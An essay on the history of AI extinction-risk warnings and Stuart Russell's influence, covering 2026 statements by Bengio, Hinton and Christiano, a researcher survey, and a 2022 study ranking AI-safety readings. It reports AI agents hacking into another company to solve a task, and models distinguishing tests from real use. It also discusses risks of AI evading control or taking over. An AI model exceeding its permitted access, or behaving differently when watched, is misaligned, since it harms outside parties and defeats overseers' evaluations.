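By 2026 some of the most senior academics in AI were talking about extinction to parliaments and on television. In March, Bengio told Canada's House of Commons that dangerous models that could evade human control were "on the horizon", and that deploying them was unacceptable. In September, Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but that nobody knew how to estimate the risk. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026)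 reports both remarks.

Hinton spoke in the week that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The Los Angeles Times explained the dispute in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), where Krueger warned that people were handing over more and more power to AI, including decisions about whom to kill in war.

These scientists could now point to real events. According to the same article, about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI had hacked into another company that summer to solve a problem. Bengio and colleagues also report that models more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes dangerous abilities harder to discover before release. That weakens an objection Gates heard in 2022, that engineers would find and fix such problems in testing.

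In November, Hinton announced that he would pass on a warning from Paul Christiano to a group of government leaders, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). Hinton had attended Christiano's lectures in Toronto, and described him as saying, more or less, that AI systems might take control within 18 months. In September, Christiano had put the probability of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15 per cent. In Toronto he said the odds would be roughly even if laboratories built as fast as they could and nobody intervened. La Nouvelle Tribune rightly calls such figures subjective.

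In 2015 Russell had lent his academic standing to ideas from people outside universities. In 2026 a Nobel laureate relayed the judgement of Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) describes Christiano as an author of an influential 2016 paper on AI safety. That paper was *Concrete Problems*. The 2015 grant round had also supported Christiano early in his career.

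LeCun still thought the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover was overblown. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he names the "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger, because he expects people to get all their information through AI.

Less famous researchers gave mixed answers in a small survey by the news site Cybernews, which questioned 103 people who had written AI papers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly four in ten wanted to slow down the most advanced AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop the most advanced AI.

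About 64 per cent of respondents found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but 49 per cent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run and only 29 per cent expected it to be bad. A press survey of 103 people can't establish what the whole field thinks, but the answers resemble those in AI Impacts' much larger surveys, where many researchers also took extreme risks seriously without expecting the worst outcomes.

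### Did the agenda prepare the ground?

The speed of the response in 2023 suggests some earlier preparation. The call for a pause came four months after ChatGPT's release, and the statement on extinction two months later. The Future of Life Institute already knew how to organise an open letter, and Hendrycks already ran a safety organisation. Governments that wanted advice could find professors who had worked on the subject for years. Russell became a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, and two of CHAI's former doctoral students, Hendrycks and Adam Gleave, were among its informal reviewers.

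Russell's campaign had also supplied some of the vocabulary that scientists who became worried in 2023 could use to describe the problem. Bengio summarises *Human Compatible* as a warning about misalignment between human intentions and AI behaviour. At the end of his account he urges his colleagues to discuss the question "what if we succeed?", which is very close to the title of the book's first chapter, "If We Succeed".

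But many AI researchers had not learned this vocabulary. Most of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 had not heard of AI alignment, eight years after Russell's first essay on the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts highly skilled in machine learning had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. So the agenda may have prepared a few influential people but not the field as a whole.

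In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Gates and Collin Burns tested which arguments appealed to machine learning researchers. They chose authors at random from three leading conferences and gave about 28 of them eight readings or talks. The participants rated each on seven-point scales for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. One of the eight was Russell's essay *Of myths and moonshine*, which AI Impacts also used in its surveys.

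In the table, 1 is the best group on each scale, and readings with the same number scored about equally.

| Overall place | Author and title | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, *More is Different for AI* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Vael Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | 3 | 2 | 3 |
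| 4 | John Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, *Of myths and moonshine* | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, *Current work in AI Alignment* | 4 | – | 4 |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Russell's essay scored fairly well on agreement but poorly on informativeness. One possible explanation is that his argument was already familiar by late 2022. The other readings can't have made it familiar, because participants read Russell and Bowman first. Researchers may also have found little in the essay they could use, because it is short, has no experiments, and is eight years older than the readings that did best.

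Participants complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear. They wanted to see empirical evidence and hear from AI researchers. Despite Russell's standing, they did not rate his essay above a talk by Gates, who is not an AI researcher but had interviewed about a hundred of them. This suggests that by 2022 these readers gave more weight to evidence about the field than to a famous name.

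The differences are small, though. Steinhardt's average for liking was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2, so chance could easily explain the gap between first and second place. Participants also knew that Gates was running the study.

Readers on the forum LessWrong raised a more serious objection in the comments on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*. The study did not ask how much each reading had changed anyone's mind. Steinhardt's series barely mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about existential risk, so researchers could easily agree with it and carry on as before. Cotra and Carlsmith argue much more directly for a serious danger, and did worst. By this reasoning, Russell's essay may have been more persuasive than its fifth place suggests, since readers must accept more to agree with it than with the winner.

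The list is also a small sample of what people thought worth showing to machine learning researchers they wanted to recruit. Three of the eight authors, Steinhardt, Schulman and Christiano, had co-written *Concrete Problems*. The list took three and a half hours, and Russell and Bowman shared the first 30 minutes. Nothing on it was mainly about assistance games. Even Gates, who came from CHAI, introduced the subject mostly through other people's work.

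RLHF and interpretability, which became central after ChatGPT, also had origins outside the agenda. The chapter headings on managing risk in the *International AI Safety Report* cover technical safeguards, monitoring, open-weight models and society's resilience. The report is written for policymakers, so it is weak evidence of what doctoral students learn. University syllabuses would be better evidence, especially a comparison of the weeks spent on assistance games with those spent on RLHF, interpretability and evaluation.

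The leaders of the field signed Russell's letter, and two of them later wrote or signed much stronger warnings. But companies adopted RLHF without the continuing uncertainty that Russell wanted. Air Mail's summary of how the field treated his proposal for a different approach to AI, "No one much listened," is therefore unfair to his campaign but closer to the truth about the proposal itself.

Much of the preparation also came from people who had not followed Russell into the subject. Tegmark, Tallinn and Krakovna had founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014, before Russell's first Edge essay, and Christiano and Steinhardt were interested in AI safety before the open letter. If Russell had stayed out of the subject, they would probably still have been ready to respond when ChatGPT appeared. But they would have had fewer allies in computer science departments, and governments would have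 had fewer senior professors to turn to who had studied the problem for years.
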